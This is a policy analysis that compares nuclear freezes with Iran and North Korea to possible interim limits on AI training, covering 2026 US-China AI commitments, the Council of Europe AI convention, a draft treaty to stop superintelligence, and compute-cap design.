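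Iran signed the Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003 and agreed to comply with it until parliament ratified it. Parliament never did, and the government stopped complying in February 2006 after the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council.

The negotiators of the Joint Plan wanted Iran to ratify the Additional Protocol as part of the final step. In the 2015 deal, Iran agreed only to apply it provisionally, as the Protocol allows, and to ask parliament within eight years to ratify it. Provisional application began on 16 January 2016, and for the next five years inspectors made dozens of visits under the Protocol.

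The United States left the 2015 deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In December 2020, days after the assassination of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop applying the Protocol unless oil and banking sanctions eased within two months. The sanctions did not ease, and Iran stopped applying the Protocol on 23 February 2021. It agreed to let some cameras continue recording for three months, but it kept the recordings, and the IAEA later reported that it could no longer account for Iran's production of centrifuges.

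It is doubtful whether Iran ended provisional application properly, since it never gave notice under Article 25 that it would not become a party. Iran presented the step as a response to American conduct. That argument works better for the 2015 deal, in which Iran had promised to apply the Protocol, than for the Protocol itself, because Iran's partner under the Protocol was the IAEA, which had done nothing wrong. No court considered the point.

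Provisional application was useful to Iran because it was easy to stop. The Protocol has no withdrawal clause, so leaving would have been much harder after ratification. Iran's parliament, which had never approved the inspections, could therefore end them to put pressure on Washington. The other governments still did better than if they had waited for ratification, because they got five years of access that parliament might well have refused in a 2016 vote.

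### Plutonium at Yongbyon, 1994 to 2002

North Korea's freeze lasted longer than Iran's and covered more. In the spring of 1994, North Korea removed about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for about five bombs, from a small reactor at Yongbyon. The United States considered bombing the site. After former President Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June, the two governments negotiated the Agreed Framework, which they signed in Geneva on 21 October 1994.

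North Korea stopped the reactor, the plant that extracted plutonium from used fuel, and the construction of two much larger reactors. It stored the fuel rods under IAEA seals, and inspectors lived near the site. An American-led consortium would build two modern power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. It would also supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. North Korea and the United States would also move towards normal relations.

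The harder steps came last. North Korea had to let the IAEA investigate how much plutonium it had made before 1992 only once a significant part of the first new reactor was complete, and it would dismantle its old plants only once both new reactors were complete. Each stage of disarmament thus depended on a construction project that soon fell years behind schedule.

Two weeks after the Agreed Framework was signed, the Republicans won control of Congress. The agreement was a political commitment that Congress had not voted on, but Congress had to fund the oil for North Korea every year, and it often paid late or attached conditions. The consortium first poured concrete for a reactor in August 2002, within months of when the reactor was meant to be running. South Korea and Japan, which paid for most of the construction, had their own disputes with North Korea.

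In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly trying to enrich uranium. They said North Korea admitted this, but North Korea denied doing so. The Framework froze plutonium plants by name but dealt with enrichment only indirectly, by referring to a 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas had renounced it. The consortium stopped the oil shipments in November. In December North Korea removed the seals and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It extracted the plutonium from the 8,000 rods that year and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

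The freeze ended within about two months, but it had prevented a good deal of plutonium production. The small reactor could have made roughly one bomb's worth a year, and the two large ones together could have made enough for dozens of bombs a year. After eight idle years the large reactors were beyond repair, and North Korea never finished them.

### The June 2026 memorandum

The latest freeze came out of the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. On 17 June Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum of understanding that gave them up to 60 days, extendable by consent, to negotiate a final deal on Iran's nuclear programme and sanctions.

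The nuclear freeze was one sentence long. According to the text in Axios' *READ* (2026), Iran would "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program" until the final deal, while the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no additional forces to the region. The United States also agreed to issue waivers for Iranian oil exports immediately, and the Treasury licensed sales until 21 August. The Joint Plan of 2013 had only kept oil sales at their existing level.

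The memorandum set no figure for enrichment, stockpiles or centrifuges. Fortune (2026) reported that the negotiators meant Iran to make no further advances, but nobody outside Iran could say how far the programme had already advanced. Iran had blocked inspectors from the bombed sites since the attacks of June 2025. Dolzikova, in *The Nuclear Question*, pointed out that talks on the programme's future would need a full survey of its present state, and that the memorandum did not mention systematic IAEA inspections. Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspections would wait for the final agreement. Iran probably gave up little by making the pledge, since much of its enriched uranium was thought to lie under rubble.

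The freeze did not last long enough to show whether it could work. Fighting broke out again in the Strait of Hormuz within two weeks (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). The United States revoked the oil licence, and on 8 July Trump called the accord "over" (Pamuk, Slattery and Ramadan, 2026). The accord formally lapsed on 17 August without an extension.

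Accounts differ on whether the two governments ever negotiated. Davenport describes meetings in Lucerne on 21–22 June and in Doha on 30 June and 1 July. MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) quotes the Iranian foreign ministry's denial that it had entered any negotiations. Both could be right, because under the memorandum, talks on the final deal were to start only once the two sides had begun carrying out the clauses on the ceasefire, the blockade, shipping, oil and frozen funds. Iran could therefore treat the two meetings as discussions of those clauses.

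As of 5 December 2026 there was no successor. Iran's foreign minister said that day that the June memorandum was still an "available basis" for talks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), while a naval commander said the strait remained closed.

### Does a freeze lock in one side's advantage?

| Freeze | What stopped | What the other side gave | Who checked | Outcome |
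|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994–2002 | Plutonium production | Fuel oil, and two reactors it never finished | IAEA inspectors and seals | Collapse, then a bomb |
| Iran and three European states, 2003–06 | Enrichment, then all related work | Trade talks and promises | IAEA inspectors and seals | Collapse, then rapid expansion |
| Iran and six powers, 2014–16 | Enrichment above 5 percent, new centrifuges, Arak | Oil revenue and suspended sanctions | Daily IAEA access | The 2015 deal |
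| Iran and the United States, June–July 2026 | Undefined further advances | Oil waivers and a pledge of no new sanctions | Nobody | Renewed fighting |

Critics of the Joint Plan argued that it conceded the main issue, enrichment, before negotiations on the final deal began. Since 2006 the Security Council had demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment. The plan let Iran continue enriching uranium to 5 percent, and its outline of the final deal included a "mutually defined enrichment programme". On the day of the agreement Rouhani told Iranians that enrichment would continue as before, and MEMRI, an American institute that translates Middle Eastern media, concluded from the text that he was right.

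The critics were right that the outline would constrain the final deal. The parties had written that nothing was agreed until everything was, so formally the outline settled nothing. But no Iranian government was going to accept zero enrichment after six powers had signed a document that assumed some would continue. Senators who distrusted the unequal ceilings in SALT I had similarly feared that those ceilings would carry over into a later treaty, although the agreement expressly said it set no precedent.

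However, their comparison used the wrong alternative. In 2003 Iran had a single test group of 164 centrifuges. After the European freeze collapsed, it built about 19,000 in seven years under tightening sanctions. The phased plan that the Europeans turned down in 2005 would have started with about 3,000, while the 2015 deal allowed 5,060. If anything locked in Iran's advantage, it was the years without a freeze. The same is true of North Korea, which made no plutonium at Yongbyon while the Framework lasted and has made it for most of the time since.

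A more serious form of the objection is that a freeze pushes money and engineers towards whatever it does not cover. Iran finished its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan while enrichment was suspended, and North Korea turned to uranium while its plutonium plants were shut. American and Soviet designers likewise put more warheads on each missile after the 1972 freeze on launchers. The Joint Plan dealt with this better than the earlier freezes because it limited both routes to a bomb and let inspectors into the centrifuge workshops. It still allowed research on better centrifuges and did not cover missiles, and Iran pursued both.

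### Does a freeze remove the pressure to finish?

The other common objection is that once the immediate danger has passed, neither side hurries to reach a final deal. Whether this happens seems to depend on how each side ranks the freeze, a breakdown and a final deal. For a freeze to lead to a final deal, both governments have to prefer the freeze to a breakdown, so that neither walks out, and prefer a final deal to the freeze, so that both keep negotiating.

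The Joint Plan roughly met that condition. Iran received about $12 billion in instalments by mid-2015, enough to make it stay but far less than the main sanctions were costing it. The fall in oil prices during the second half of 2014 made it poorer still. The six powers had stopped the programme's growth, but Iran remained only months from a bomb's worth of uranium, and they wanted it to be a year away. The deadlines slipped, but neither side could ever comfortably do without a deal.

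In the European talks, the suspension itself gave the Europeans nearly everything they wanted, while Iran got little besides promises. The Europeans therefore had no reason to hurry, and Iran had less and less reason to stay. Something similar happened with North Korea. Plutonium production had stopped, the new reactors were expensive and unpopular in Congress, and some American officials reportedly expected the North Korean state to collapse before anyone had to deliver them. In both cases, the side that had promised benefits in return for the freeze lost interest in finishing the deal. The record gives less support to the usual warning that the state accepting a freeze will pocket the benefits.

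RUSI's *The Peace That Was Not One* repeated the objection in 2026, warning that putting off the hardest questions could entrench the crisis. The memorandum is a poor test of this because the war resumed within weeks. CFR's *Trump's Iran Deal May Be Over* argues that the memorandum's collapse showed that Iran's main priority was control of the Strait of Hormuz. If so, the nuclear freeze was never the main thing either government wanted from the deal, and it ended when their bargain over shipping failed.

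## Existing AI commitments and draft treaties

The parallel statements on SALT II and New START took their numerical limits from treaties that negotiators had already finished, and even a freeze has to define what stops. By December 2026, governments had very little agreed text that could define limits on AI. One binding treaty on AI is open for signature, but it does not limit how powerful a model anyone may train. The United States and China have promised each other to talk. The detailed proposals for limits come from research institutes.

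| Instrument | Date | Legal force in December 2026 | Limit on training AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Open since September 2024 | A binding treaty, but not yet in force | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Political commitment | None |
| US–China understanding on humans in military decisions | November 2026 | Political commitment, without a published joint text | None |
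| UN talks on autonomous weapons | November 2026 | A decision to start drafting | None |
| Draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | November 2025 | None, because no government has adopted it | A ban above 10²⁴ operations |

### The Council of Europe's Framework Convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its members negotiated the Framework Convention on AI with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

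Parties to the convention agree to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must follow principles such as transparency and accountability, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, and assess the risks of AI systems. One clause comes close to a limit by requiring each party to consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it judges incompatible with human rights. A party can conclude that it needs neither.

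Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 21 parties had signed by October 2026, but only the EU had ratified, on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if the four remaining ratifications all arrived in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

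The three required ratifications will likely have to come from the 19 of the Council's 46 members that are outside the EU. The EU is joining on behalf of its 27 member states, so none of them has signed separately. Fifteen of the 19 have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Getting three of those 15 to ratify is still easier than getting ratification from the 44 states named in the test ban treaty, so the delay looks more like a lack of urgency than a flaw in the rule.

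The Framework Convention has no clause on provisional application. Signatories could agree separately to apply it provisionally, as the parties to the CFE treaty did in 1992, but they have not done so. Until a signatory ratifies, it has only the duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention not to defeat the Framework Convention's object and purpose, and it is hard to see how a government could defeat general principles. For example, a police force that used a biased AI system for two years would harm people, but its government could still carry out the convention fully afterwards.

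Some of the convention's content has spread without provisional application. In November 2024 the Council's AI committee adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing the effect of AI systems on human rights, which any government can use voluntarily. The EU declared on ratification that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act, which has taken effect in stages since February 2025. European companies therefore have to follow many of these rules whether or not the convention enters into force. Existing national law did the same for the Arms Trade Treaty's export rules.

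### What the convention leaves out

The exemptions in Article 3, which sets the convention's scope, matter more for limits on advanced AI than the slow ratifications do.

The convention does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. A government could therefore ratify the convention without applying it to its intelligence agencies' AI systems.

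Research and development is also excluded if the system is not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training a very large model inside a company's data centre would normally fall under this exemption, however capable the model became, although this is the stage that a cap on training would regulate.

The rules for private companies are looser than those for public authorities. A party must apply the full convention to its own authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's main chapters to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. Only three signatories had done so by October 2026. Norway and the EU chose to apply the main chapters, the EU through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.

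The United States signed the convention on the first day, under President Biden, but has neither ratified it nor made a declaration about private companies. Its ratification would count towards the five required, but President Trump has since rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). China did not take part in the negotiations and has not signed. The convention therefore does not constrain China, which has the second-largest AI industry, and places very little constraint on the United States, which has the largest.

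### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

The United States and China have dealt with AI mostly through their leaders' meetings. In May 2024 officials from the two countries discussed AI in Geneva, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) describes the September 2026 talks as the first official ones solely on AI since Trump returned to office. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held them just before Xi's state visit to Washington.

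After the visit, the United States and China published separate lists of results and signed no joint document. The White House published its list as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the fact sheet's wording on AI. Xinhua published the Chinese list as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

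| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Emergencies | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Name for the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout, with no such agreement listed |

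The close match suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. The difference in name may be harmless, since Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. But researchers normally reserve the term for a future system far more capable than people, and an official who read it that way could decide that a cyberattack by an ordinary AI agent was not an "SI incident". After SALT I, a dispute arose over "heavy" missiles because the two sides had chosen not to define the word.

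Neither list defines an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. By contrast, the memorandum that the American and Soviet governments signed in 1963 to set up their Cold War hotline had an annex specifying the cable route and equipment. Their 1971 agreement required them to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. Both agreements were binding from signature, without ratification.

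The AI channel could take the same form. An American president would probably not need a vote in Congress to accept a duty that only involves sharing information. A signed text would also help get the other side to answer calls. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the two militaries promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

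The dialogue and the channel are currently political commitments. Both governments wrote that they "agree" to them, a word the State Department advises officials to avoid in documents that are not meant to be binding. But two separate, unsigned press documents that include no withdrawal procedure and do not define the central term are poor evidence that either government intended a legal obligation.

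### Guardrails and human involvement in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting of the year. Less is on record about what they agreed on AI than in September, and most of it comes from people other than the two leaders.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. The official Chinese account, Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, does not contain the phrase "minimum guardrails" or list any guardrail. In that account, Xi proposed that the two countries coordinate against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", in a list of proposals that also covered trade and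 Taiwan. Trump named "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

The understanding on military AI rests on Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In a television interview on 20 November, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
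- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These promises differ. A drone that chooses and attacks a single vehicle on its own would break the first but probably neither of the others, because attacking one vehicle is hardly a major operation. All three leave "involved" undefined. An officer who approves a hundred computer-generated targets in ten minutes is involved, though most people would not say the officer controls the attacks.

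The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military decisions, so China has not publicly committed itself to the American version. Bessent may still be right, since such accounts are selective and a general call for human control would cover weapons too. The Biden–Xi statement of 2024 covers only nuclear weapons, but it is the firmer commitment because both governments published it. More than a week after Shenzhen, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work.

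All of this is political, because nothing in either government's conduct shows an intention to be legally bound.

The two governments also want different things from further talks. In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China wished to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Bessent told the interviewer that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the summit. A country that is behind usually gains more from a limit than the leader does, and Chinese officials have not proposed a numerical limit that would bind their own companies, so these positions do not show that China is the more willing partner.

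None of these steps was tied to a pending treaty. When Reagan undertook not to undercut SALT II, the treaty's text defined what the promise covered, down to the number of launchers. The promises of 2026 have no such text, so neither government can apply anything provisionally, and Article 18 of the Vienna Convention does not apply. If the incident channel stopped operating next year, neither side would have broken international law. The two presidents expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

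On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters in China and without the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). In September, ministers from the Group of 20, including China, agreed on a political statement that favoured innovation and training for workers. The article describes no limit on AI development in either the agreement or the statement.

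### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

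The conference belongs to the 1980 convention on particularly harmful conventional weapons, which regulates each kind of weapon through a separate protocol. A new protocol takes effect six months after 20 states consent to it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers took 33 months from adoption to entry into force. If the experts finish on time, governments choose a binding protocol, and ratification takes as long as it did for lasers, the rules would take effect in about August 2031. They would cover only weapons, not the training of AI models.

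### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues want governments to prevent its creation until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

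The draft has fifteen articles. The first ones state its purpose, define terms and create the bodies that would run the agreement. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states, and a technical body would coordinate verification. The central articles restrict AI training, place AI chips under supervision, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. The rest cover inspections, disputes, action against violators, revision and withdrawal.

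The draft would limit training through compute thresholds, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, and training below 10²² would be unrestricted. The draft would also require governments to account for any group of more than 16 chips as powerful as an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022.

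A short calculation shows how these numbers fit together. The time to reach a threshold is

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip).

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, assuming low-precision arithmetic and half its peak speed. Ignoring the difficulty of splitting the work among many chips, the times are:

| Chips | To reach 10²² operations | To reach 10²⁴ operations |
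|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours |

Somebody with 16 hidden chips could therefore exceed the lower threshold in a week, but would need two years to reach the banned level. The draft leaves the first risk in place because removing it would mean policing every small computer room. A large data centre could break the ban in an afternoon. Occasional satellite passes were enough to monitor missile silos under SALT I, but monthly inspections of a data centre would miss nearly everything.

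This is why most of the mechanisms in the draft concern chips. Intelligence and police agencies would find existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. States would gather these chips in monitored facilities and track each new one from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make them. Monitors would then have to tell whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. Research would be harder to control because it leaves much less trace than large numbers of chips, and for this Scher and colleagues rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

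The ban would apply to training runs smaller than those behind models that were already public when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The agreement would work like a freeze in that people could keep using existing models, but it would also bar developers from repeating training runs of this size.

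A fixed limit on training compute would not keep AI capabilities frozen, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations in 2028 could be much more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025. Scher and colleagues accept this and want the thresholds to be adjustable after the agreement takes effect. They also prefer that only a small number of governments have to approve a change. That makes the treaty quicker to update, but it moves decisions away from the legislatures that approved the original thresholds.

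### Who must join, and how they could leave

No government has adopted the draft, so it is not a pending treaty, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not yet exist. The agreement is designed to start with two governments, without waiting for a long list of ratifications, and then to try to draw in the rest through access to AI infrastructure and sanctions on reluctant governments.

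Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A joint American and Chinese halt without wider enforcement would last until the next country caught up, "likely in a couple of years". These are rough guesses, but they are useful for judging an interim arrangement, because a short bilateral deal would need to cover about two years while other governments ratified.

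The draft deliberately makes withdrawal hard. A state could leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, the phrase used in the SALT I Interim Agreement, but it would have to give twelve months' notice instead of six. During that year it would have to help the technical body certify that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. A government that withdrew from SALT I could start building silos the next day, while one leaving this treaty would first have to give up its ability to build dangerous AI. I doubt that either great power would sign this, although a weaker clause would let a government leave with its chips intact and resume training within hours.

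Scher and colleagues describe a staged implementation of the treaty, from present arrangements to the full agreement, along with steps that governments and others could take immediately. Some steps must come before others, because nobody can enforce a cap on training without knowing where the chips are.

The case for the draft depends mainly on how likely superintelligence is to end in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and that AI companies are not on course to control such systems. They concede that the agreement would sacrifice useful technology, give up the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand would think these drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Even without a high risk of extinction, governments worried about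 cyberattacks or biological weapons could use the same chip records and monitoring to enforce a much higher cap.

### A framework first and limits later

States could also begin with a treaty that contains almost no limits. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), a paper for the Canadian research centre CIGI, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed that states agree on common aims and institutions for AI in one convention and then add specific duties in separate protocols. A legislature can approve general aims more easily than a ban on AI training, and a smaller group of willing states can adopt a protocol without waiting for the rest.

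The time between adopting a framework treaty and bringing binding limits into force can vary widely. Governments signed a framework convention on the ozone layer, with no binding cuts, in March 1985. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and took effect in January 1989, less than four years after the framework. For climate change, governments adopted the framework in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol entered into force only in 2005, without the United States. The ozone case had advantages that AI may lack, since few companies made ozone-depleting chemicals and the largest of them was developing substitutes it could sell.

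The Montreal Protocol also lets its parties tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. They can do this by a vote if they cannot reach consensus, and the change binds every party without new ratifications. Legislatures accepted this in advance when they approved the protocol. A similar rule could let an AI treaty lower its training thresholds as algorithms improve, and it would partly answer the objection that a small council was changing the law on its own.

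Under the framework approach, states that wanted to act before negotiators had written a protocol with numerical limits could apply only the framework itself, which provides for meetings, reports and research. The draft by Scher and colleagues contains numerical limits that states could apply on the day they signed, but governments would find it far harder to sign than a framework.

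## Designing AI limits that apply from signature

If the United States and China signed a treaty that capped the computing used to train AI models, and approval took as long as it did for New START, the treaty would enter into force about ten months after signature. The two governments could apply some of it on the day they signed. Other parts would need a vote in Congress first, and a few would depend on equipment that nobody has built yet.

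No such treaty is close. Just before the September 2026 Trump-Xi summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, called a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, said that both countries' faith in AI as a source of advantage "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". The design is still worth working out in advance, because the provisions that require the least trust are close to what the U.S. and Chinese governments are already discussing.

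### Ten months of progress

METR, an American research group, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's task length is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's mostly software tasks, this length doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Over a wait of *t* months it therefore grows by a factor of

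2^(*t*/3.6), which for ten months is 2^2.78, or about 6.9.

The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the same trend continued, they would reach about 185 hours, more than four working weeks, before the treaty took effect.

This assumes that the trend continues, and a sevenfold rise in task length does not make a model seven times as useful or as dangerous. Better algorithms contribute to the growth along with larger training runs, so a cap on computing would have prevented only part of it. Sevenfold is the growth the two governments would face if they did nothing while they waited.

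Recent evidence suggests that AI progress is accelerating. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, and the loss measures how badly a model then predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a separate METR study of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the gain to AI systems doing research.

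### How a fixed cap loosens

If the two governments applied a cap from signature, it would start to weaken immediately as algorithms improved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, after *t* years, a cap of 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) would allow a model that would have taken 10²⁶ × 6^*t* operations at signature. The middle column below uses this estimate, and the others use half and twice that rate on a logarithmic scale.

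| Time since the cap was set | Progress slows (2.4 times a year) | Progress continues (6 times a year) | Progress speeds up (36 times a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 2 years | 6.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |
| 5 years | 8.8 × 10²⁷ | 7.8 × 10²⁹ | 6.0 × 10³³ |

The SALT I Interim Agreement had a five-year term. In the middle column, a cap fixed for that long would, by the end of its term, allow models that would have needed a million H100 chips running for 25 years at the start.

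The cap itself might slow algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, one technique gives a 1.1-times gain at 10²⁰ operations and a 4-times gain at 10²⁵. Developers who could not run larger experiments might miss methods that only work at a larger scale. But in *Updates from METR report* (2026), he counts METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks as evidence against this.

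Progress could also speed up, because a cap would give developers a strong reason to assign researchers to efficiency. Similarly, SALT I froze launchers but left designers free to increase the number of warheads. The five-year figures are too uncertain to plan around, but even at the slowest rate in the table, the cap would loosen 88-fold.

A cap of 10²⁶ operations would also be fairly loose from the start. If signed in January 2026, it would have stopped few of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of them, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The count includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post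 on the forum LessWrong.

"Most" means the strongest models may have used more. Replying to that post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that methods found since then have tripled efficiency. If he is right, the cap would have blocked the model when Anthropic first trained it but would allow an equally capable one today.

McCandlish warned that a legal threshold set only at 10²⁶ operations would miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. That figure was meant for regulating large developers, and a ban at the same level would be much more severe. The ban would also weaken quickly. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, 10²⁵ operations would achieve in about 15 months what takes 10²⁶ now. Governments would have to halve the cap every 4.6 months to keep it equally strict, which is a good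 argument for short terms and thresholds that can change without a new treaty.

Negotiators could instead cap something closer to capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thought this was a better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because efficiency accounts for so much of the recent acceleration.

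The drawback of limiting pretraining loss, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers train a model by rewarding good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with nearly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

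An outsider such as a government also cannot measure a model's loss without access to the model and an agreed set of test data, but it can roughly estimate the computing used in training from the chips and the time they ran. An interim cap should therefore count operations at every stage of training, and officials could use loss and capability tests as evidence when they revise the cap.

### Six provisions and what each needs

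| Provision | Interim arrangement that fits | What each government can check in December 2026 | What would fail first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Executive agreement, binding from signature | Whether the other side answers | The definition of an incident |
| Declarations of large data centres | Provisional application | Buildings and power supplies, by satellite | Rented capacity abroad, and military sites |
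| Notice of large training runs | Provisional application | Very little | The definition of a single run |
| Training-compute cap | Interim agreement approved by Congress, with parallel statements until then | A rough upper limit, from chips and time | The number, as algorithms improve |
| Chip monitoring | Joint trials, then the treaty in force | Some sales records, but not what the chips are doing | Chips missing from the register |
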